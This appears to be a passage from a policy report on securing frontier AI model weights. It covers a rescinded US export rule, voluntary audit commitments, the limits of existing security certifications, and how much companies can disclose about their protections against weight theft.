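The US government also briefly planned to control the export of weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which created an export category for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models. Companies would have needed a licence to send the covered weights to most countries, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and certain allied countries.

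The requirements were due to apply from 15 May. Two days earlier, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

The rule would have affected owners more than thieves, because a spy who copies weights is already breaking the law and would ignore a licence requirement. It could have stopped a company from placing its newest model in a poorly protected data centre abroad, which would have left fewer copies to attack. The government also kept its power to restrict individual models, as it showed with its June 2026 directive on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

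### Audits and secrecy

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, may lead to more outside checks. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The audits will be most informative about weight security if those standards specify which attackers a company must be able to stop.

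Existing audits leave much of this open. Anthropic and OpenAI both have ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports, which many technology companies use to show customers that they manage security properly. An auditor might confirm that a second person approved every request for the weights over the past year, but that wouldn't show whether a skilled attacker could bypass the approval system.

Anthropic's other outside checks have similar limits. About once a year it commissions a review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but that review doesn't judge the results. A risk report must have an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information.

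Companies have good reason to keep some details secret. Anthropic removed parts of its public roadmap to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. If it published its limit on outgoing data, a thief could send the weights out just below that rate. But the figure would also let independent researchers check whether the limit was low enough, so keeping it secret could hide a weak defence.

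Outsiders who work inside the company could reduce this problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, and that the White House accord encourages similar steps elsewhere. If their access extends to security, the evaluators could see the actual limits and try to get around them. They would also add to the number of insiders, so the company would have to vet them as carefully as its own staff.

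A company could publish more without helping attackers much. After fixing the weaknesses that a simulated theft exposed, it could report what access the testers started with, how close they came to the weights and how long they went unnoticed. Anthropic's 2025 report mentions simulated attacks and OpenAI's framework mentions similar tests, but neither gives the results.
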